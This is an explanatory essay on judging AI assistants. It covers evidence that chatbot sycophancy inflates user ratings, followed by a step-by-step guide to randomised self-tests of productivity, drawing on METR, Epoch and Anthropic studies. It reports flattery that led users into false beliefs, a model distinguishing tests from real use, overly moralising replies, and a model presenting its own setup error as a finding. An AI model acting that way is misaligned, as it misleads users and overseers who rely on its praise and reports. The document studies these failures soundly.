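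Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had noticed something its measurements had missed.

OpenAI's A/B tests with a small number of its users recorded approval. A count of thumbs-up ratings shows how many people liked an answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model helped. The testers also relied on impressions, but they were experienced and were judging how the model behaved rather than reacting, as ordinary users were, to how it treated them.

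After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users quickly complained. One of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. People can notice flattery when it is crude enough. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later described as too sycophantic as well, so users seem to have been slower to object to milder flattery.

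In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let testers' doubts block a release even when A/B tests looked good. But it still had commercial reasons to please people. An internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold.

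Developers' own tests suggest that newer models are less sycophantic. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had declined from one generation of its Claude models to the next but had not disappeared. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, reports a marked improvement over Sonnet 4.6, though overly discouraging or moralising replies became slightly more common. According to the card, the model can also largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has found only modest effects of this on behaviour so far, but it is a reason for some caution in applying the test results to ordinary conversations.

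### What a high rating implies

A simple model shows how much a user can infer from liking an answer. Suppose that

rating = real help + pleasingness

where pleasingness is whatever makes people like an answer without helping them. Both parts average zero, so a rating of 2 means two points better than average. If they are independent and follow bell curves, then

expected help = rating × variance of help ÷ (variance of help + variance of pleasingness)

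When the variances are equal, a rating of 2 implies expected help of 2 × 1/2 = 1. When pleasingness has four times the variance of help, the user feels just as pleased, but the same rating implies expected help of only 2 × 1/5 = 0.4.

Now suppose a company develops ten versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest average rating. The table shows what the company can expect to get if help has a variance of 1.

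| | Equal variances | Pleasingness has four times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the chosen version | 2.18 | 3.44 |
| Its real help | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Its pleasingness | 1.09 | 2.75 |

Choosing by real help alone would give the company an expected 1.54. Choosing by rating always gives it less. The more pleasingness varies, the more users like the winner and the less it helps them. Collecting more ratings wouldn't solve this, because every rating includes pleasingness.

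Selection also makes it harder for users to tell the remaining versions apart. If a company keeps only versions rated about 2, the most pleasing of them must be the least helpful, because each rating is the sum of how pleasing and how helpful the version is. A user who likes them all equally can't tell which are more helpful.

Some answers please the user much more than others for reasons unrelated to how much they help, and she can't tell how much this affects her rating. This noise is a more serious problem than the bias that would result if training made every answer more pleasing by the same amount.

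Help and pleasingness may be correlated, though. Suppose again that pleasingness has four times the variance of help. If their correlation is 0.5, a rating of 2 implies expected help of 0.57 instead of 0.4. If their correlation is −0.5, the same rating implies expected help of 0. How strongly a user's approval indicates help therefore depends on whether pleasant answers also tend to be useful for the kind of question she asks.

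### Praise in personal conflicts

In personal conflicts, the pleasant answer is often that the other person is to blame. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

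They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the other, participants sent eight messages to a supportive or critical chatbot about a conflict from their own past. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item on a seven-point scale after a supportive reply than after a critical one.

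| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the supportive AI more, and many described it as objective, fair or honest. In their messages to the other person, 50% of those who received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

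In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the reply lower when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much, so general scepticism about AI didn't protect them.

Cheng and colleagues measured everything right after one interaction, so the experiments don't show whether anyone later lost a friend or changed their mind about the advice. They also didn't include a neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. In the imagined conflicts, human judges had agreed that the person was in the wrong, so participants preferred advice that most readers would have called worse. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right to stand their ground.

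The Reddit result helps to show why criticism from a chatbot that tends to please is more informative than its praise. Suppose a model backs 51% of people who are in the wrong and, generously, 90% of people who are in the right. If 100 people of each kind ask it for a verdict, it will back 90 who are right and 51 who are wrong, so someone it backs has a 64% chance of being right, only 14 points above the 50% they started with. It will criticise ten who are right and 49 who are wrong, so someone it criticises has an 83% chance of being wrong.

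The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A user who gets a satisfying answer about a quarrel can check whether it does either.

### Advice that people follow

Following advice is a stronger sign of approval than rating it highly, but it doesn't show that the advice was good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies and interests. The researchers contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

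Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who also received some suggestions. People followed advice about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. But at follow-up, the well-being of those who discussed a problem was no better than the control group's on a combined score from ten questionnaires. It had been slightly worse straight after the conversation, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant than talking about hobbies.

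This trial doesn't show that people overrated the advice. Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better, and the two groups' answers were similar, as were their well-being scores. But someone who felt better after getting career advice could truthfully say so without knowing that a chat about gardening might have done as much. And since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

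One conversation may also be too short to reveal much. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. That difference is too small to matter much to any one person, but it doesn't support the idea that regular emotional conversations with a chatbot improve people's lives.

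### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Unlike participants in laboratory studies, these users had chosen to talk to a chatbot. An AI model flagged conversations that could weaken users' judgement, including some where Claude encouraged false beliefs, made moral judgements for users, or made personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner.

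Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk and across topics. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Still, if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

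Some conversations contained signs that harm had already occurred. When users seemed to have sent a message or made a decision that went against their own values, ratings were below average. That is expected, because the researchers often identified these cases from expressions of regret. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone who doesn't realize the belief is false may think the conversation went very well. The ratings cover single conversations, so they don't show how many people changed their minds later.

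Training doesn't always reward what users approve of. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited risky replies, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. The share of risky answers barely changed. Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It favoured risky answers less than users seem to, but it didn't reliably reject them.

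### A discovery that wasn't one

In 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the case in a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A newspaper's collection of cases can't show how common such crises are or how often ChatGPT caused them.

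The conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for false beliefs suggest how someone can become so convinced of one. Most often, the user asked for confirmation, received it, and built a larger claim on it. After a few hours, the user may remember dozens of confirmations, but they all come from one model responding to one conversation. Each reply depends on what came before, so asking "are you sure?" for the thirtieth time adds almost no evidence.

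A more useful check is to start a fresh conversation with the memory feature off and describe the claim as someone else's. OpenAI has said that memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases, and that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This setup avoids both problems, though the model may still repeat its mistake.

The AI Security Institute suggests rephrasing statements to a chatbot as questions, because emphatic statements encourage sycophancy, according to Malwarebytes' *Asking AI for personal advice is a bad idea, Stanford study shows* (2026). "What is the strongest reason to think this formula doesn't work?" is therefore a better prompt than "I've found a formula that works". Stanford (2026) reports that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. However, a chatbot can produce objections to almost anything on request,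 including a sound idea, so an objection is useful only if the user can check it.

A claim as large as the recruiter's needs a human expert with no reason to be kind. He could ask a mathematician to look for the first step that fails. He could also test the formula without relying on anyone's opinion. If it defeats the encryption that protects internet traffic, it should decipher a message that a stranger has encrypted.

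The analyst can adapt these checks to a quarrel with a colleague. Suppose he supplied the data for the arrears report and is angry that she sent it to the director without showing him first. She asks her assistant whether she did anything wrong, and the answer is no. She then opens a new conversation and describes the quarrel in the first person, as he would. If the answer is now that he did nothing wrong, she has learned that the assistant's answers favor whoever is asking, and she can ignore both. If the answer still favors her, it counts for more, though it is based on her account of his side.

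### When liking a tool is a good sign

This doesn't mean that people generally like tools that are bad for them. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

The AI Security Institute's trial provides some direct evidence that a chatbot people like more can also help them more. The researchers randomly gave some participants' chatbots access to personal details, such as their age and their answers to questions about the problem. These participants were slightly more likely to follow the advice (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Among those who followed it, people with the personalised version gave it slightly more credit for making them feel better. People with the personalised version also reported slightly higher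 well-being two to three weeks later. So the version people valued more seems to have been better for them, though it didn't raise their well-being above that of people who had talked about hobbies.

Both differences were small, and participants reported both outcomes themselves, so a generally cheerful person could have scored high on each. Participants also chose whether to follow the advice, so the comparison of their opinions is weaker evidence than the comparison of well-being.

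A tool made for well-being has had clearer benefits. In a randomised trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), people with access to an app called Flourish gained more in positive mood over a semester than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster. This shows that an AI app can improve how people feel for longer than one conversation, but not that the people who liked it most gained most.

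How much a user likes an AI tool says most about its usefulness when bad answers soon cause visible trouble. If an assistant writes a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work, the analyst will be annoyed within a minute, however friendly the explanation was. Her opinion of its formulas will therefore reflect how often they work, at least when the failures are obvious. She gets much less feedback on its advice about colleagues. If it advises her not to apologise to one of them and she doesn't, she may never find out what an apology would have achieved.

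A user who distrusts a chatbot's praise shouldn't treat harshness as honesty. A chatbot that finds fault with everything is as uninformative as one that praises everything, and Anthropic's tests show that reducing sycophancy can come with more unduly discouraging replies. She needs an assistant whose verdict depends on the quality of the work. She can test this by giving it, in separate conversations, one piece of work that an expert has judged good and another that the same expert has judged bad. If it praises both, she should give its praise of her own work very little weight.

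## Measuring the tool's effect on your own work

Giving an assistant one good and one bad piece of work shows whether its praise means anything. Finding out whether it saves time is harder, because the analyst can write each report only once. She can get around this by doing many similar tasks and flipping a coin before each one to decide whether to use the assistant. She still won't know how long any one task would have taken the other way. But the coin flips make the two groups of tasks alike on average, so the tasks she does alone show roughly how long the others would have taken without the assistant.

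### A test with a coin

The steps below are a small version of METR's 2025 trial. In *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, Shore (2026) recommends much the same design to software teams.

1. Choose one outcome and write it down, along with the number of tasks in the test. The analyst might choose the minutes she spends on a short district briefing before the director accepts it.
2. List the tasks and forecast how long each would take without the tool.
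3. Flip a coin for each task: heads for "tool", tails for "no tool".
4. Log the time, including writing prompts, checking the output and repairing it.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which tasks had help to grade the finished work.
6. After the last task, and before adding anything up, write down how much time you think the tool saved.
7. Compare the logarithms of the times.

Writing down the outcome beforehand stops her from picking one afterwards. If she tracked four unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would have a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Stopping as soon as the result looks good also makes a false alarm more likely, so she fixes the number of tasks beforehand too.

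She forecasts how long the task will take before flipping the coin that decides whether she uses AI, because people who know they will have AI tend to forecast shorter times. She should then put the forecast away, because her work may expand to fill the time it allows. Shore plotted 112 tasks from the making of the video game *Star Citizen* and interprets the results as showing this effect, since about one in six tasks had taken exactly as long as estimated.

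Flipping a coin for each task also spreads both ways of working across the same weeks. If she worked alone in May and with the assistant in June, a better spreadsheet template introduced in June would make the assistant look more helpful than it was. A task assigned to the assistant group stays in that group even if she doesn't use the assistant for it. Otherwise she could move tasks on which the assistant looked hopeless into the other group.

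Without a quality grade, a tool that produces worse work faster would seem to help. An automatic check can't replace that grade. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed a benchmark's tests. Headings or phrasing can reveal which drafts were AI-assisted, so the analyst should put every briefing into the same template and ask the grader to guess which ones had help. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the grading isn't really blind.

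The estimate in step 6 lets her check how far off her impression is, which she can't do from the time log alone. She has to write the estimate down before she sees the result, because afterwards she may think the result is what she believed all along, like the participants who reported their new opinions as their old ones.

### Twelve briefings

Suppose the analyst tests the assistant on 12 briefings and the coin happens to give her six of each kind. Times are in minutes.

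| Briefing | Coin | Forecast | Time taken | Time ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | No tool | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 3 | No tool | 60 | 78 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Tool | 90 | 54 | 0.6 |
| 5 | No tool | 90 | 81 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Tool | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 7 | Tool | 120 | 84 | 0.7 |
| 8 | No tool | 45 | 72 | 1.6 |
| 9 | Tool | 45 | 81 | 1.8 |
| 10 | No tool | 120 | 132 | 1.1 |
| 11 | Tool | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
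| 12 | No tool | 60 | 84 | 1.4 |

She takes the natural logarithm of each number in the last column and averages the logarithms for each group. The averages are −0.13 with the tool and 0.21 without it, a difference of −0.34. Since e^−0.34 is 0.71, she took 29% less time with the tool.

Logarithms suit this comparison because a tool usually changes times by a proportion rather than a fixed number of minutes. If one task takes twice as long as forecast and another takes half as long, the two should cancel out. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which looks like an overrun, but the average of their logarithms is zero. Logarithms also limit the influence of a single extreme case such as briefing 9.

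The drawback is that a ten-minute task counts as much as a four-hour one. A tool could speed up a dozen short tasks, greatly slow down one long one, and still look good on this scale even though she spent more time overall. So she should compare the totals too. Both groups of tasks had forecasts totalling 405 minutes, and she took 342 minutes with the tool and 483 without it, so the tasks done with the tool again took 29% less time.

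However, the times vary too much for 12 briefings to show whether the assistant saves her time. The standard deviation of the logarithms of the times within each group is 0.31, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 52% less time to 6% more. This result wouldn't refute her if she believed that the assistant had halved her time, or a colleague who thinks it makes no difference.

### How many tasks are enough

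She can work out in advance how many tasks she needs in each condition:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the conditions in log time, and σ is the standard deviation of the log times within a condition. The difference between two averages, each over n tasks, has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only one time in 20 if the tool had no effect. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

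The table assumes that σ is 0.5, which means that about two thirds of tasks take between 0.61 and 1.65 times as long as a typical one. The last column assumes ten tasks a week.

| True effect of the tool | δ | Tasks in each condition | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as fast | 1.10 | 4 | 1 week |
| Twice as fast | 0.69 | 9 | 2 weeks |
| 1.5 times as fast | 0.41 | 24 | 5 weeks |
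| 1.25 times as fast (20% less time) | 0.22 | 79 | 16 weeks |
| 1.2 times as fast (17% less time) | 0.18 | 118 | 24 weeks |
| 1.1 times as fast | 0.10 | 432 | 86 weeks |

(With very few tasks she should add one or two to each condition, because the formula treats σ as known when she has to estimate it.)

A personal test can show within a couple of weeks whether an AI tool doubles your speed, but it can rarely detect a small speedup.

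Far fewer tasks are needed when their times vary less. With the σ of 0.31 from her briefings, the analyst would need about 14 tasks in each condition to detect a 29% saving reliably. Forecasts can reduce the number further. If they correlate with actual times at 0.6 on the log scale, about as well as the forecasts by developers in METR's study did, adjusting for them removes 0.6², or 36%, of the variance and reduces the number of tasks needed by the same share.

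Running a longer test only partly solves the problem of small effects. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* reports interviews with 16 people who run experiments on how much AI helps its users. They said results are hard to interpret because AI systems change quickly and users' skill keeps changing. After 24 weeks, the analyst might have accurately measured the effect of a version of the assistant she can no longer use.

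### One developer's test

The programmer Mike Judge ran a test of this kind in 2025 and described it in *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025). Judge had told someone that working with AI was about 25% faster, but began to doubt that figure a week later after reading about METR's trial. For each task, Judge estimated how long it would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded the start and end times.

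In the six-week test described in *Where's the shovelware?*, Judge was a median of 21% slower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Judge calculated that it would take another four months of data to tell whether AI was helping or hurting.

Judge got the most important things right by estimating first and then letting a coin flip decide whether to use AI. But Judge also chose, did and timed the tasks, having just read that AI slows developers down. Someone who has come to doubt a tool may give up on it sooner or work harder without it. Start and end times also don't account for bugs that turn up the following week or show whether the code was equally good with and without AI.

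Judge argued, correctly, that a doubling of speed would have produced a significant result. If there had been only ten tasks in each condition and σ was 0.5, a measured slowdown of 21% would have a confidence interval from 24% less time to 94% more. Doubling speed means taking 50% less time, which is well outside that range.

The other conclusions are weaker. Judge thought the result was exactly in line with METR's, but the interval is so wide that the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. The interval would even include Judge's original impression of being 25% faster, which means taking 20% less time. Four more months would have given Judge about four times as much data and roughly halved the interval's width.

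Judge also advised developers who find the tools clunky to "trust your gut". The test doesn't support this advice, because it couldn't show whether Judge's own gut feeling was right. The tools have also improved a lot since 2025, so anyone who wants to know whether AI doubles their speed now would have to run the test again.

### When people won't work without the tool

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to find out how newer tools affected developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the trial's results are unreliable. METR again assigned tasks at random. The 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 software projects.

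| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include no change, and METR thought the data was only very weak evidence about how much the effect had grown. Some people online still took the results as evidence that AI now makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, pointed out that METR had not claimed this.

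The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because random assignment would have meant doing half their tasks without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

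Leaving out such tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on seven tasks and cuts each of three others from 20 hours to two. If the developer submits only the seven, the measured saving will be 10%. The saving across all ten tasks, averaged on the log scale, is 53%.

Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, the finished ones make unaided work look faster than it is.

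Time logs became unreliable when developers worked with several AI agents at once. If a developer gives an agent a job at ten o'clock, spends 40 minutes on something else and then takes ten minutes to check the result, the job could be logged as either ten minutes or 50. Users can avoid this confusion by deciding beforehand to count only the minutes they actively work on a job, but they can easily lose track of those minutes while switching between tasks.

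METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gains. That assumes the developers were right about which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives this assumption some support, since its developers had a fair idea of where AI would do best. METR also noted that only a minority of tasks and people were missing, which limits the bias. But some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they wrote fewer tests or less documentation with AI, part of the measured saving came from doing less.

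METR learned about the missing tasks from developers' comments and their refusals to work without AI. The time logs alone would have suggested that AI made little difference to the new developers. But a refusal shows only that someone values the tool, which may save them effort without making them faster. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

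The analyst could easily spoil her own test in the same way by leaving out the briefings she dreads. She should keep a list of the tasks she leaves out, with a forecast for each. If the list gets long, her result applies only to the tasks she didn't mind doing by hand. She could also make the test less unpleasant by rolling a die and working without the assistant only when she rolls a one or a two. She would then do about two thirds of her tasks with the assistant, and would need only about 13% more tasks in total than if she flipped a coin.

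### Old tasks and new ones

The choice of tasks matters even if nobody withholds any. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the tasks people would do on a typical day before AI from the tasks they choose once they have it. In its example, a software engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and changing code. Without AI, each document and each code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes.

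With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, which makes the engineer 33% more productive. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, a gain of 50%. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Neither is the gain in value, which METR illustrates by assuming that

value = √(documents × code changes)

On that assumption, value rises by 41%, from 4 to about 5.7. The gap between the measures grows when AI has a larger effect on one kind of task. The last column of the table shows METR's second example, in which a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

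| | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The gain on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting effort to work that AI has made faster. Measuring the gain on new tasks gives too high a figure, since it counts hours as saved that nobody would have spent without AI, as with the researcher's website. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it take so little time.

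Value lies between the other two measures only if people choose their tasks to produce as much value as possible and know how much AI speeds up each one. METR's first trial shows that people can badly misjudge that speedup, so the order of the three measures could be different in practice.

The analyst will therefore probably understate the assistant's value to her if she uses a list of briefings from before she had it. She will overstate that value if her list includes the 20 charts she now makes because they take no effort. She could mark the tasks she would have done anyway and calculate the saving separately for those.

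### Comparing two tools

People who refuse to give up AI may still be willing to use one model instead of another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment based on this idea. All participants had the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time.

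People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. A fixed task prevents participants from withholding jobs they would hate to do with the weaker model, and counting only active hours excludes waiting time.

The speed-up compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how long the job would take without AI. It also applies only to a single job with a clear numerical goal, and to the level that Opus users reached in eight hours. The ratio could differ for an easier or harder goal. The analyst couldn't run this test alone, because she would know the answer by the time she tried the second tool. She would need several colleagues to do the same briefing.

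*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a larger version that does include a comparison with unaided work. Engineers would use the latest AI on about 50 set tasks, averaging an hour each, at a cost of roughly $10,000 for every new model. Testing experts in a valuable field might cost ten times as much. But the plan is to estimate rather than measure how long the tasks would take without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. This makes the experiment affordable, but it relies on the same kind of imagined comparison that misled METR's developers.

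If the question is only which tool produces better work, one user can answer it by giving each model the same task, because each starts with no memory of another's attempt. The research organisation Epoch AI did this on a larger scale in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

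Some of the failures would be easy to miss in a polished report. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the labour, since the models may have met the easier requirements.

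Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a top score on such an index doesn't show that a model can do a particular job unaided.

Epoch's results may not apply to a housing charity, but the analyst can compare two assistants herself. She can give both the notes for five old briefings and ask the director to grade the results without knowing which assistant wrote which. She shouldn't let a chatbot do the grading, because Hong and colleagues found that AI did worse on tasks that involve judgement. This comparison leaves out her own contribution. The assistant that writes the better first draft may not save her more time, because its mistakes may be harder to find.

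### Time that other people spend

Even a careful log of one person's time can miss work that the tool creates for others. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found signs of this in records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records, from a company that tracks the work of software teams, covered about 300 million events, such as saved code, completed tasks and calendar appointments.

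Chen and Stratton compared the change in output at firms that adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. They looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as someone types or chats, and agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

| | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
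| Code submitted for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | No significant change | No significant change |

Agents led to much more code but no clear increase in finished work, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They traced the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision. They found no evidence that the average task had grown, which could also have explained why firms wrote more code without clearly finishing more tasks.

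The firms chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is reliable only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed similarly. It also averages over everyone in a firm, including people who never used the tools, so it understates the effect on those who did. Still, an engineer in one of these firms could have measured a real gain in coding speed while a colleague's review of the code used up part of the time saved.

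The same could happen with the analyst's briefings. She spent 141 fewer minutes on the six she wrote with the assistant than on the six she wrote alone. If the director needed an extra 15 minutes to check each assisted briefing, that would take up 90 of those minutes, and the charity would save only 51. She can find out by asking the director to log the time spent checking all 12, without revealing which ones the assistant helped to write.

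## Whether to go by measurement alone

By the end of a coin test, the analyst has two estimates of how much time the assistant saves her. She wrote one down from memory and calculated the other from her log. If they differ, she needs a rule for what to do with the first. There are two candidates:

- The strong rule gives impressions no weight at all. If she hasn't measured something, she has no grounds for an opinion about whether the tool helps with it.
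- The weak rule lets a good measurement win whenever the two conflict. Where they don't conflict, or where she has no measurement, her impression still counts for something.

The rules differ on writing up meeting minutes, a task she has never timed. She feels that the assistant saves her half an hour on each set. Under the strong rule, that feeling is no reason to keep using the assistant for them, but the weak rule allows her to carry on until a log shows otherwise.

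The two rules can also differ when she has a measurement. If she had believed that the assistant halved her time on the 12 briefings, she would have to replace that belief with the 29% saving in her log under the strong rule, but not under the weak rule, because the log is too imprecise to rule out a halving. A log that shows faster work also doesn't disprove her impression that the work was more tiring, since that is a different claim.

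### The argument for the strong rule

The case for ignoring impressions has three premises:

1. Impressions can be wrong without feeling wrong.
2. Users can't tell the occasions when their impressions are reliable from the occasions when they aren't.
3. Adding a poor judge to a good instrument makes the result less accurate.

If all three are true, the analyst can't safely use her impression even some of the time, because she wouldn't know when to trust it. She would do better to leave it out.

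Pilots can face an extreme version of the first problem, because hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, impairs reasoning but can leave people feeling more confident and relaxed than usual. In *Lucky to be rational* (2008), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a pilot who works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her calculation, even if she made no mistake.

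The altitude is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone is reasoning rather than about the question itself. It has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives a more ordinary example, in which a hospital doctor prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He should be less sure of his diagnosis until he has rechecked it.

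In another of Christensen's examples, someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. If the other 20% always get them right, a person who matches their confidence to their chance of being right should now be only about 20% confident in their answer, however obvious it seems. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee has no reason to change her mind.

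METR's trial of early-2025 tools can play the same role for an AI user. It shows that people who feel faster with AI can be badly mistaken, which gives the analyst a reason to doubt her own feeling of speed, even though the trial didn't cover rent briefings. This reason doesn't apply to her director, who has seen only the time log.

The third premise has the most data behind it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers information about a person and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information. Both were used to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. Meehl had only 16 to 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl (1996) later gathered 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic)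 and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate than the experts in 64, about as accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in eight. Four years later, Grove, Zald and colleagues calculated in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in between 33% and 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

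*The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, by the philosophers Bishop and Trout, describes a finding that supports the third premise more directly. When people choose between applicants for a job or a university place, they make worse predictions from a file plus an unstructured interview than from the file alone. The interview adds an unreliable impression to more reliable evidence. Interviewers rarely discover this. An academic may think highly of the many colleagues she interviewed, but she never meets the ones the department would have hired without interviews, who might have been better still. Someone judging an AI tool likewise doesn't see how the same work would have gone without it.

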